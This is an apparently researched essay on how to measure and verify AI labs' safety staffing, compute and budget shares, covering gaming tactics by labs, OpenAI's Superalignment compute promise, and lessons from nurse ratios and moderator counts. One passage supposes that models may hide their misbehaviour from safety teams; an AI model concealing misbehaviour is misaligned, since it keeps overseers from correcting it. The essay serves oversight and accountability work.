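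Moving 1,000 people costs more than relabelling 100 but may still cost less than hiring. A wholly owned subsidiary needs lawyers, new contracts and a second payroll. Employing people through an agency means paying the agency's margin. If that margin were $40,000 a person each year, the total would be $40 million a year, not much less than the cost of hiring. Outsiders would probably notice, because the company's reported headcount would halve while its products and offices stayed the same. A listed company also usually reports the employees of its whole group, so its headcount would still include staff moved to a subsidiary, though not those moved to an agency.

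No lab is known to have done any of this to improve a safety figure, and so far none has had much reason to. A lab that did would probably combine methods. For example, relabelling 50 people and hiring 56 also gives 10%, and the real hires would make the announcement believable.

### Quieter ways to reach the number

The lab could hire 111 people and still gain much less than it appears to. Epoch AI roughly estimates that AI researchers' pay ranges from about $50,000 a year for postdocs to more than $30 million for a few stars. If the 111 are recent graduates who cost $150,000 each in total, the lab spends about $17 million a year on them instead of $55 million. Hiring junior researchers can be legitimate, since every senior researcher was once junior, but 111 arriving at once would take up much of the time of the 100 people already there. Safety's share of the payroll would help to reveal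 such hiring. If everybody else costs $500,000, that share rises only from 5% to 6.6%, while safety's share of staff doubles.

A lab that reports full-time equivalents can raise its safety share without hiring anyone. It can state that its 900 capabilities researchers each spend a ninth of their time on safety, or a little over half a day a week. That adds 100 FTE, and the safety share is 10%. Some of the researchers might really spend that time on safety, but checking requires records of how people spend their time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) rates such records as harder for a company to collect than a count of its researchers, and suggests that outside groups could build the time-tracking software.

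The easiest way to game the ratio may be to employ real safety researchers and give them too little to work with. OpenAI's Superalignment team still had about 25 people when the company disbanded it in May 2024, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Any fair count would have included them, but Kahn's sources said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

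The same article reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, never came back to work after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Kahn's sources said that from then on he had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it. But he did not formally leave until the following May, so an accurate headcount would have included him as safety staff for about six months. The sources also said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its chips. A headcount would show this loss of influence only as the loss of one person. A team can also lose authority without anyone leaving, which was part of the worry about OpenAI's Preparedness team.

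### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

A compute share looks like the better measure, since the Superalignment team had the people but lacked the chips. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published in July 2023, promised 20% of the compute the company had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, "over the next four years".

Ten months later, six people familiar with the team told Kahn it had never received anything close to that. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team did publish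 experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said the trouble got worse after the fight over Altman's job, and one said it had been there from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew's summary, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only around 1 to 2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

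It is harder than it looks to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the wording left room in at least three places.

The first is the base, which "secured to date" fixes at July 2023, so chips that OpenAI obtained later don't count. Many readers missed this. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a fifth of all its compute, including later chips. "Secured" is also unclear, since it could cover chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet installed. OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had secured, so nobody outside the company could work out what 20% of it was.

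The promise was just as vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1 or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, and its total then doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800. It would have 1,500 units to use over the four years.

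| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, every year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1.3% |

The reading in the top row amounts to fifteen times as much compute as those in the bottom two. Newspaper readers were most likely to come away with that reading, although the words "to date" rule it out. On the reading in the bottom row, a team that received 1% in its first year was exactly on schedule, and OpenAI has until July 2027 to supply the rest. The text permits this reading, though I doubt anybody who read the announcement in 2023 understood it that way.

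The last gap is which work counts toward the commitment. The announcement called the Superalignment team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so Kahn's description of a promise to the team goes slightly beyond the text. The announcement also distinguished this work from OpenAI's existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe. In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research. NDTV reports that OpenAI said it would keep the promise, and that Altman described it as 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company". By then, neither the senators' question nor Altman's answer mentioned the original base for the 20%, and "superintelligence alignment" had become "safety efforts". The senators asked for the actual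 percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes without giving one.

### What the lab can measure and outsiders can't

OpenAI could settle most of this from its own records. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra models after tests suggested that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, a company chart showed that the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while those for other models rose by 17.2%. A company that can track its chips this closely can also report how many its alignment researchers used.

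Outsiders learn only what the company publishes. Even from these two percentages, they can't tell what share of the chips Astra had. Assuming the total stayed the same, it was about 23% before the restrictions. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups try to estimate from public sources how labs divide their compute. Such estimates can separate research from serving customers, as Gan's did for one lab, but they can't separate safety research from other research.

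Exact compute records also don't show what each computing job was for. Somebody has to label a job as "safety", and that label is even easier to change than a person's title. A handful of engineers could relabel a month of computing jobs without anybody else noticing, whereas a hundred relabelled employees would all know that their titles had changed.

Monitoring is the most tempting item to count as safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new system for catching dangerous model behaviour adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run models) that it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI will bear this cost rather than bill customers for it. OpenAI has not said that the monitoring counts towards its 2023 promise. A careless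 reader could easily mistake the 20%, which is a share of the monitored compute, for a share of all the company's compute.

Suppose a lab uses 1,000 units of compute, 20 of them for safety research, so its safety share is 2%. It then starts monitoring the models it runs, which takes another 100 units. If the lab counts those units as safety, its share rises to 120 out of 1,100, or 11%. The monitoring may well prevent harm, and the engineers who build it belong in the middle count, but the lab is doing no more safety research than before. Its safety compute will also keep growing as it trains more models, because there will be more to monitor. A demand for a share of compute therefore needs separate figures for research and safeguards.

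A team's share of compute also depends on the unit used to measure it. If a lab gives its safety team 10 of its 100 chips, but those 10 are old and work a quarter as fast as the others, the team has 10% of the chips and 2.7% of the computing power. If the New Yorker is right about the oldest hardware, this problem is not just theoretical. A lab could also offer its safety team plenty of chip hours that nobody else wants, with no guarantee that an experiment will finish before a product team needs the chips.

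### Charging costs to safety

A budget share includes both people and chips, which is presumably why the scientists who called for one third in 2023 chose it. It is also the easiest of the three measures to raise without changing anything in the lab.

The invented lab has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them on safety. Each researcher costs $500,000 a year, for a total of $500 million. The lab spends another $1.5 billion on computing for research, and its safety staff use 2% of that, or $30 million. Safety therefore costs $50 million in pay and $30 million in computing, a total of $80 million out of $2 billion, or 4%.

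The finance department now divides the cost of computing by headcount instead of by use. Safety staff are 10% of the researchers, so they are charged with 10% of the computing, or $150 million. Adding their pay brings the total to $200 million, which is exactly 10% of the budget. The lab has not moved any money or given any researcher more computing. Dividing shared costs by headcount is a normal way to handle rent or electricity, so the lab would not look dishonest unless somebody asked how it had divided the cost of computing.

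The lab could instead buy $120 million of chips out of the same computing budget, record them as a safety purchase, and let other teams use them most of the time. This would also bring safety spending to $200 million. Accounts normally spread the cost of equipment over the years it is used, so with a five-year life only $24 million would count in the first year, and safety's share would be about 5%. But a lab that publishes its own figure, outside the accounts, can count the whole purchase in the year it needs a good number. A lab can also raise the safety budget through pay, since one star researcher on $30 million adds as much as 60 researchers on $500,000 each.

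Audited accounts are of limited help to campaigners because accounting rules have no category for safety. Accounts usually separate research and development from sales and administration, and some give personnel and computing costs. In Anthropic's accounts, computing cost nearly three times as much as personnel, which suggests that any budget share would mostly reflect spending on computing, though part of that computing serves customers. Auditors check that the total for research is fair, but have no reason to check which research it paid for. If a lab printed a safety figure elsewhere in its annual report, the audit would not normally cover it.

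### The three measures side by side

| | Staff share | Compute share | Budget share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility from outside | Partial, through names, titles and papers | Almost none | Company totals at best |
| Room in the definition | Large: mixed jobs, part-time work, contractors | Large: base, period, purpose of each job | Largest: the same problems, plus shared costs |
| Cost of faking | Low, but many employees would know | Very low, and few would know | Very low, and few would know |
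| Ease of audit with inside access | Fairly easy: interview people and look at their work | Easy for amounts, harder for purposes | Hard: depends on how the lab divides shared costs |
| Closeness to safety work done | Fair, and weakening as AI agents do more | Good for experiments, poor for work that needs few chips | Weak, because price and effort differ |

Faking the staff share would not cost a lab much more than faking the compute or budget share, but it would involve many more people. The compute share best reflects the work of staff in the narrow count, since alignment and interpretability researchers mostly run experiments. It poorly reflects the work of people who write launch rules or investigate incidents, because they could do excellent work on a laptop.

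Chan and colleagues, who propose metrics for tracking how far AI automates AI research, argue that metrics work best in combination because each can make up for another's weaknesses. Using several metrics together is probably also the best defence against gaming. If the lab with 2,000 employees relabels 100 people as safety staff but leaves safety's share of compute at 2%, its compute per safety researcher halves. The lab would have to explain the drop or relabel a matching amount of compute, which gives an auditor a second thing to check. The defence is weaker when one decision changes two figures. For example, if the lab allocates computing costs to teams in proportion to headcount, relabelling staff also raises safety's reported share of compute.

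### AI agents and the meaning of a headcount

A headcount treats every researcher as one unit of research. This was always a simplification, and it has become a much bigger one with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) put the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. If a researcher costs $2,000 a day, the AI costs more than the researcher.

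Suppose the invented lab pays each of its 1,000 researchers $2,000 a day. The 900 capabilities researchers each use $2,400 of AI a day, but the lab allows the 100 safety researchers only $600 each.

| | People | Pay per day | AI use per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 100 | $200,000 | $60,000 | $260,000 |
| Capabilities | 900 | $1,800,000 | $2,160,000 | $3,960,000 |
| Safety share | 10% | 10% | 2.7% | 6.2% |

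Safety has 10% of the researchers but about 6% of the research effort, measured by cost. The gap grows as agents do more of the work. If everyone's AI use rises tenfold and pay stays the same, safety's share of the effort falls to 3.3%, while its share of headcount stays at 10%. Further growth in AI use could bring its share of the effort down to almost 2.7%, which is safety's share of AI use. Giving safety staff the same $2,400 would close the gap and cost $180,000 a day, or about $45 million a year. The real cost would probably be lower, since a lab doesn't pay list prices for its own models.

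The $600 is invented, and no lab has published AI use for safety staff separately. A lab could easily do so. OpenAI has already reported that median use of its agents grew 56-fold in research, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal between November 2025 and June 2026. A campaigner should ask for totals rather than medians, because a few heavy users can greatly increase the total without changing the median. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 a day, nearly ten times the median. If 100 of the invented lab's 900 capabilities researchers used $23,000 a day, safety's share of effort would drop from 6% to about 4%, while the median for capabilities staff stayed at $2,400.

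Spending on AI is also a poor measure of results. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models, so the same dollar buys more in some jobs than in others. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do. They may gain less because progress in safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. The Anthropic experiment in which models far outperformed two human safety researchers suggests otherwise, but it covered a single problem. A lab under pressure to raise the figure could also run agents on pointless safety tasks, which would require even fewer people to cooperate than relabelling computing jobs.

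Automation can also make a lab's staff ratio look better. Chan and colleagues warn that it might lead companies to employ fewer human researchers. If the invented lab replaced 500 of its 900 capabilities researchers with agents, its safety share would rise from 10% to 20% without any new safety work, and perhaps without any slowdown in capabilities. The lab would then meet a regulator's 20% requirement.

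People still matter, though. According to The Next Web, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A headcount still shows how many people are available to direct and check the agents, but it is no longer a good estimate of how much research a lab does.

### Which measure to use

The staff share is still the best of the three measures for outsiders, because it is the only one they can even partly check. A journalist who follows the same named people for two years can catch crude relabelling, but has almost no chance of catching a finance department that divides its costs differently. The staff share works better for noticing changes than as a target. Before repeating a compute or budget share that a lab volunteers, outsiders should ask what total it is a share of, what period it covers and what it counts.

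An auditor with access to a lab's records should use the three measures in a different order, starting with the compute share, split into research and safeguards and including the AI agents that each team uses. The staff list then serves as a quick check. If half of the 200 people on a lab's safety list were relabelled, the chance that ten random interviews would miss all of them is less than one in a thousand, provided that people feel free to answer honestly. The budget share comes last because it mostly combines information the auditor already has with decisions about shared costs, which the auditor would have to examine anyway.

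Employees can tell without these percentages whether their own team is short of resources, because they know how long they wait for chips to run a safety experiment, how often managers refuse a request, and whether capabilities teams face the same refusals. Kahn's sources had this knowledge, and it revealed more about the Superalignment team than its headcount of 25 or the promise of 20%. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. An employee who wants to help can keep a dated record of requests and answers, but should get legal advice before showing it to anyone outside the company.

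## What staffing numbers have achieved in hospitals and on social media platforms

Governments have required hospitals to meet minimum staffing levels and social media platforms to publish their staffing numbers. In hospitals, the minimums clearly raised the number of nurses per patient, and in Queensland they probably saved lives. On platforms, the published counts of content moderators gave journalists and researchers data to use, but there is little sign that they improved moderation.

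### Nurse ratios in California and Queensland

California has limited the number of patients per nurse since January 2004. The limit on general medical and surgical wards was six until 2005, when it fell to five. In intensive care it is two. The rules, in *R-37-01 regulation text* (2003), prevent many of the tricks an AI lab could use. Only licensed nurses count, and the state issues the licences. A nurse manager counts only while giving direct care. Hospitals may not average over a shift, so quiet hours can't offset crowded ones, and renaming a ward doesn't change the ratio it must meet. Hospitals must also record which nurse had which patients on every shift.

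In *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes*, Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2010) studied the law's effects at 294 California hospitals. They grouped the hospitals by staffing in 2000–2002 and looked at them again in 2005–2006. Their main outcome was "failure to rescue", the share of patients with a serious complication, such as sepsis, who died.

| Patients per nurse before the law | Hospitals | Change in patients per nurse | Change in failure to rescue |
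|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 | 53 | 7.06 to 4.71 | 17.7% to 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.43 to 4.27 | 17.1% to 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.57 to 3.90 | 16.8% to 12.9% |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | 3.44 to 3.45 | 16.0% to 12.7% |

The law clearly changed staffing, since the worst-staffed hospitals improved most and the best-staffed hardly changed. But deaths fell least in the worst-staffed hospitals (top row), where they should have fallen most if the extra nurses had saved lives. A regression based on how much each hospital had to change its staffing also found no significant effect on deaths, though the estimate was imprecise.

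Aiken, Sloane and colleagues (2010), in *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used a 2006 survey of 22,336 nurses at 604 hospitals in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Nurses on medical and surgical wards had an average of 4.8 patients in California, 6.8 in New Jersey and 6.5 in Pennsylvania. Each extra patient per nurse was associated with 13% higher odds of death for surgical patients in California, 10% in New Jersey and 6% in Pennsylvania. Aiken and colleagues estimated that, with California's average staffing, New Jersey would have had 13.9% fewer surgical deaths and Pennsylvania 10.6% fewer.

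This study looked at a single point in time, and a hospital that hires more nurses may also have better equipment and managers. Cook and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared hospitals with each other, but it disappeared when they looked at changes within hospitals. *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation* compared California with 12 states that had no such law. In that comparison, failure to rescue fell more in some California hospitals than elsewhere, but infections caused by medical care rose more in some.

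The best evidence in favour of ratios comes from Queensland. From July 2016, 27 of its public hospitals had to average one nurse to four patients by day and one to seven at night on medical and surgical wards. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 that had no ratios, before the change and two years after it. The data covered about 490,000 patients. The odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios and did not change significantly in the others. The savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions were more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. *RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021), a presentation of the results, puts the number of deaths avoided at 145.

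The Queensland study has weaknesses too. The government chose the 27 hospitals instead of drawing them at random, and it helped pay for the research. Only 36 of the 55 hospitals had reliable staffing figures, which came from surveys that about three in ten nurses answered. Even so, a comparison over time with a control group is better evidence than a snapshot of three states. Overall, ratios reliably raise staffing and may well save lives. Campaigners who cite nurse ratios as proof that staffing rules work should also mention the California result.

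### What hospitals gave up to meet the ratios

Licensing determines who counts as a nurse, but hospitals could still change their other staffing arrangements. Of the California nurses whom Aiken and colleagues surveyed, 34% reported less use of unlicensed care staff since the law, 27% reported cuts in support such as housekeeping and ward clerks, and 43% reported more use of agency nurses. Hospital leaders described similar changes in the California HealthCare Foundation's *Assessing the Impact of California's Nurse Staffing Ratios on Hospitals*. Some hospitals had cut support staff, so registered nurses had to bathe patients. Many had created "float pools" of spare nurses to cover meal breaks, because the ratio applied at all times.

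A nurse could therefore have fewer patients but more to do for each of them. Aiken and colleagues found no evidence that this harmed patients, and it is only one possible reason for the disappointing result in California. A lab could similarly hire safety researchers while cutting the engineers who run their experiments.

Fines came much later than the ratios. At first, the state could make a hospital write a plan to fix a violation but could not fine it, so the large changes in staffing happened without fines. Since 2020, hospitals have faced unannounced inspections and fines of $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one, according to the California Department of Public Health's *AFL 20-04*. But all the staffing violations found in one inspection counted as one until January 2026, when each day below the ratio became a separate violation, according to the department's *AFL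 26-04* (2026). If the amounts are unchanged, a hospital caught for the first time after 20 understaffed days would have owed $15,000 under the old rule and could owe $585,000 now.

### Content moderators on social media platforms

In July 2018 Facebook said it had more than 30,000 people working on safety and security. About half were content reviewers, including contractors and employees of partner firms. By 2021 it put the number at 40,000. The public couldn't learn from these totals what the other staff did or which languages the reviewers could read.

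Article 42 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to report how many people they dedicate to moderation in each official EU language, and to describe those people's qualifications, training and support. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains these requirements. *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, by INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, collects the figures from reports published around the start of 2025.

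| Language | Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 212 | 1,524 | 4,187 |
| Spanish | 3,110 | 531 | 543 |
| Portuguese | 2,088 | 160 | 264 |
| German | 470 | 532 | 250 |
| Latvian | 4 | 22 | 11 |
| No language needed | Not listed | Not listed | 5,747 |

YouTube and Meta counted their reviewers differently, so the table's figures don't mean that YouTube has twenty times Meta's capacity to moderate English. YouTube put people who review material such as images in a separate "agnostic" group, which makes up nearly half of its total. Meta's figures include reviewers who also handle posts from outside the EU. Spanish and Portuguese account for two-thirds of its listed reviewers, many of whom presumably work on posts from Latin America. The figures for smaller languages, such as German and Latvian, are probably easier to compare.

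Outside auditors check these reports, but the platforms choose the auditors, and the EU largely left the auditors to decide what counts as accurate. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) reviewed the first 19 audits. Auditors assessed the Article 42 disclosures about moderation at 17 platforms. X and Booking.com failed. Five others, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, complied only partly, and LinkedIn's auditors could not reach a conclusion. These verdicts also cover details such as training, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the headcount was wrong. Zornetta found that most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own documents.

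A common template has not solved the problem. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports to use one, which covered the second half of 2025, and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight platforms studied. Its main tests covered user numbers and moderation decisions, not staff, so it is only indirect evidence about the headcounts.

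The disclosures did let outsiders ask better questions. During the war that began in October 2023, the Daily Dot could report that X had 12 moderators who spoke Arabic and two who spoke Hebrew. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* used the EU figures to compare the number of moderators with the volume of posts in each language, and found that millions of EU users of smaller platforms, including X, post in languages that have no moderators.

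*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimated what share of hateful tweets Twitter's reported staff could review. It assumed that three people review each tweet and that reviewers get through 100 tweets an hour. On those assumptions, the staff could review about 25% of hateful tweets in German but only 1% in Spanish. Reviewing 80% across eight languages would cost about 16.6% of the company's annual revenue. Campaigners can base a precise demand on numbers like these because they connect staffing to a result.

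It is much less clear that publication made any platform hire moderators or moderate better. INACH complains that none of the reports explains how a platform decides what to remove. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that the system rewards platforms for publishing reports, at the expense of what the reports are meant to achieve. Headcounts also leave out the removals made by software alone, which accounted for 72% of Facebook's hate-speech removals and 89% of Instagram's in the reports that INACH reviewed.

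### What made a count useful

Nurse ratios worked better than moderator counts partly because hospitals had to meet a legal minimum, while platforms only had to publish a number. Four other conditions also made the nurse figures more useful, and few of them hold for AI safety staff.

| Condition | Nurses | Content moderators | AI safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders define who counts | Yes, through licences | Partly: the law names the job, and companies fill in the details | No |
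| Each person has a known task | Yes: a set number of patients | Mostly: posts to review | Only in some jobs, such as reviewing alerts |
| Somebody inspects the number | Yes, a state agency | Partly: auditors whom the platforms choose | No |
| There is an outcome to check it against | Yes: deaths and readmissions | Partly: harmful posts missed | Barely: serious incidents are few, and labs find many of them themselves |

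Written rules for who counts as safety staff can replace only part of what a licence does, because a nurse can lose a licence, while nothing similar happens to a product engineer whose employer calls them a safety researcher.

A deeper problem is that the ratio doesn't compare safety staff with a known task. A ratio of one nurse to five patients makes sense because caring for those patients is the nurse's job. The number of capabilities researchers doesn't measure safety work in the same way, since ten of them might produce one model a year that needs testing, or twelve. If a lab with 30 testers goes from three launches a year to twelve with the same staff, it drops from ten testers per launch to 2.5, but its safety-to-capabilities ratio doesn't change. For testing and monitoring teams, staff per launch or per thousand alerts would be closer to a nurse ratio. Alignment research has no obvious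 equivalent, because nobody knows how much of it a safe model needs.

An outcome to compare staffing against is even harder to find. The Queensland study needed hundreds of thousands of patients to detect its effect. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and the disasters that worry people most have not happened, so no similar study of safety staff is possible. Smaller incidents are more common, but a better safety team will find more of them. Cook and colleagues had this problem with bedsores and stopped using them as a measure. The best-staffed hospitals reported more bedsores each year even as fewer of their patients died of complications, possibly because attentive nurses were recording more cases. A lab that doubles its monitoring staff may also report more misbehaviour by its models, which would make a rival that looks less closely seem safer.

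Grades for safety practice could substitute for outcomes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which experts grade AI companies. The summer 2025 index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. Anthropic also comes first and Meta last in McAleese's staff counts from that September, but OpenAI has a better grade than DeepMind with half as many safety staff. This is very weak evidence that staff numbers matter, because two random rankings of four labs would agree on both first and last place one time in twelve. Both lists also favour labs that publish more, which could produce a match even if staffing had no effect on safety practice.

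### From more safety staff to safer AI

Since nobody can test the link directly, the case for demanding more safety staff depends on an argument. It needs at least four premises:

1. The added staff do safety work that the lab would not otherwise have done.
2. That work finds real problems, or produces fixes that hold up.
3. The lab acts on the results, even when this costs it time or money.
4. The lab does not use up the gain by taking more risk elsewhere.

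The first premise fails if the lab has only changed job titles. It can also fail with real hires, if product teams stop checking their own models because a safety team now exists. California's nurses took on work that aides used to do, and a lab's new safety staff could similarly replace existing safety work instead of adding to it.

The second premise is most plausible for staff who test models and build safeguards. Up to a point, more testers can cover more risks in the same time. It is less certain for alignment research, where one good idea may be worth more than fifty additional people, though a larger group is more likely to include the person who has it.

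Many critics of the labs focus on the third premise and argue that a safety team without authority changes little. The biggest difference between safety researchers and nurses is that a nurse who has time to check on a patient can often help that patient directly, while a researcher who finds a flaw usually needs somebody else to delay a launch or pay for a fix. Suppose 100 safety staff find 20 serious problems a year and the lab fixes five of them. Doubling the staff might at best raise the number fixed to ten. If the lab kept the same 100 people and fixed three-quarters of what they found, it would fix 15.

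OpenAI's record supports this view in part. Its Superalignment team could not get the chips it asked for, but the restrictions on its Astra models show that test results can sometimes change what the company does. A safety team with authority also needs enough staff. A team of three with a veto could not examine every model that a large lab trains, so it would have to approve most of them on trust. Headcount is therefore best understood as limiting how much a safety team can examine, while its authority limits how much its findings affect the lab's decisions.

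The fourth premise deserves more attention. Better safeguards may let a lab release a more capable model, or release it sooner. The public could still be better off, as long as the added risk from such releases offsets only part of the safety gained. But a lab that hires 100 safety staff in order to launch twice as often may end up no safer than before, and its safety share would reflect the hiring but not the extra launches.

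Some critics reject the whole argument because they think lab safety teams do no useful work. They expect the methods that make today's models behave to fail on systems much more capable than people. Until then, they argue, safety teams help the labs continue by making products easier to sell and reassuring politicians. If they are right, a higher safety share could even do harm by providing more reassurance.

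Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because keeping a model from helping someone make a pathogen, or catching one that can break into computers, is useful whatever happens with later systems. The more serious version concerns only superhuman AI. The disagreement there depends on two questions that we can't answer by counting staff: whether today's safety methods will carry over to much more capable models, and whether labs would slow down if they had no safety teams to point to. Someone who thinks the methods won't carry over and the labs would slow down should campaign for a limit on what labs may build, not for a higher staff ratio.

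## Writing a staffing demand and checking whether it is met

Campaigners can ask a lab to publish its safety headcount, to keep its safety share from falling, to explain any fall, or to reach a minimum. All of these except publication depend on a starting figure that outsiders trust, and no lab has published one. Campaigners will still be drawn to the minimum because it is the easiest to put in a headline.

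### Choosing what to ask for

Without a starting figure, a campaign can easily set a minimum that is too low or too high. Suppose it demands that 10% of the people who work on frontier models be safety staff on the middle count. The invented lab with 140 safety staff out of 600 could move 80 of them to product work and still comply. A lab at 2% would need about five times as many safety staff as it has, and relabelling existing staff would be the quickest way to get them. No evidence supports choosing 10% over 5% or 20%.

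If campaigners demand that the share never fall, they don't have to choose a number, but the first published figure becomes a permanent minimum. A lab that expects the demand has a reason to report a low first figure. Later it may hesitate to hire safety staff in a good year, because each hire raises the share it must maintain.

Asking a lab to explain any fall is a milder demand. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, has a similar requirement. A developer that materially changes its published safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). But a lab asked to explain a fall can write "we reorganised to integrate safety more deeply" every year, and a campaign can only judge that explanation if it has two comparable figures.

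So publication usually has to come first, although publishing moderator counts did little by itself to improve social media platforms. Cotra (2026) similarly worries, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI before labs make structured, standardised claims that anyone could check. Staffing is much easier to check, but someone still has to define the number before an auditor can check it.

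A sensible demand is therefore for labs to publish their staffing figures now and, from the second year, to explain any fall. Demanding a minimum can wait until several labs have published two or three years of comparable figures.

Labs can't easily say that staffing figures are too sensitive or too hard to produce. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its research and development compute (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*), and counting people is simpler than classifying computing jobs. But the estimate covered a single week, 13 to 20 July, which the company chose, so a demand should fix the period in advance.

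### A model clause

The following text is for a lab that agrees to report once a year. A regulator or a large customer could use it with small changes.

> 1. By 31 March each year, the company will publish the number of its safety staff, the number of all staff who work on frontier models, and the first as a percentage of the second. It will list the teams counted in each number.
> 2. Safety staff are people whose main job is alignment, interpretability, testing for dangerous abilities, or building technical safeguards. General training from human feedback, policy enforcement and corporate security do not count.
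> 3. Each number is the average of the counts on the last day of March, June, September and December of the previous year.
> 4. A person on a half-time contract counts as half. A person who divides their time between safety and other work counts under their main job.
> 5. The company will report contractors, agency staff and fellows separately, by type of work.
> 6. The numbers cover the company and every subsidiary it controls. The company will name any team that left its payroll during the year and say who does that work now.
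> 7. If the company reorganises its teams or changes a definition, it will publish the current year and the two previous years under both the old and the new arrangement.
> 8. The company will publish the share of its research and development compute that went to safety research in the same year, with safeguards as a separate figure.
> 9. An outside auditor with access to the staff lists will check the numbers and publish its findings. A named executive will sign the report.

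Averaging the count over four dates makes it harder for a lab to time its hiring around the count. The rule on divided time misses some safety work, but it stops the lab from counting a fraction of everyone's week as safety work.

Items 6 and 9 borrow an idea from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes verifying that labs have slowed down by checking how they use their compute. Dean and Larsen recommend that a lab state explicitly that it isn't using the loopholes they consider most dangerous, such as running work on computers outside the company. Such loopholes can distort a lab's reporting without anybody deciding to deceive. Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive and board who have to publish this statement will check it internally, because they won't want to find out later that it was false.

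If the lab will accept only part of the clause, items 2 and 7 are the most important to keep. A badly chosen total can still show a trend if the lab restates it, but a count is uninformative if its definition can change.

### Pairing the headcount with compute

Item 8 is there because relabelling people doesn't give them any more chips. The obvious figure to calculate is compute per safety researcher, but labs guard their total compute closely. A relative version needs only the two percentages. If *s* is the safety share of staff and *c* is safety's share of compute, then a safety researcher's compute, relative to that of everyone else on frontier models, is

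[*c* / (1 − *c*)] ÷ [*s* / (1 − *s*)]

Suppose a lab gives safety 6% of its compute, as Anthropic estimated for that week, and has a safety share of 12%, a figure invented for this example. Each safety researcher then has 0.47 times as much compute as a colleague in other work.

That isn't necessarily neglect. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so a share of compute doesn't show the whole effort. The relative figure's level therefore means little, but a sudden drop in it is a reason to ask who has joined the safety list.

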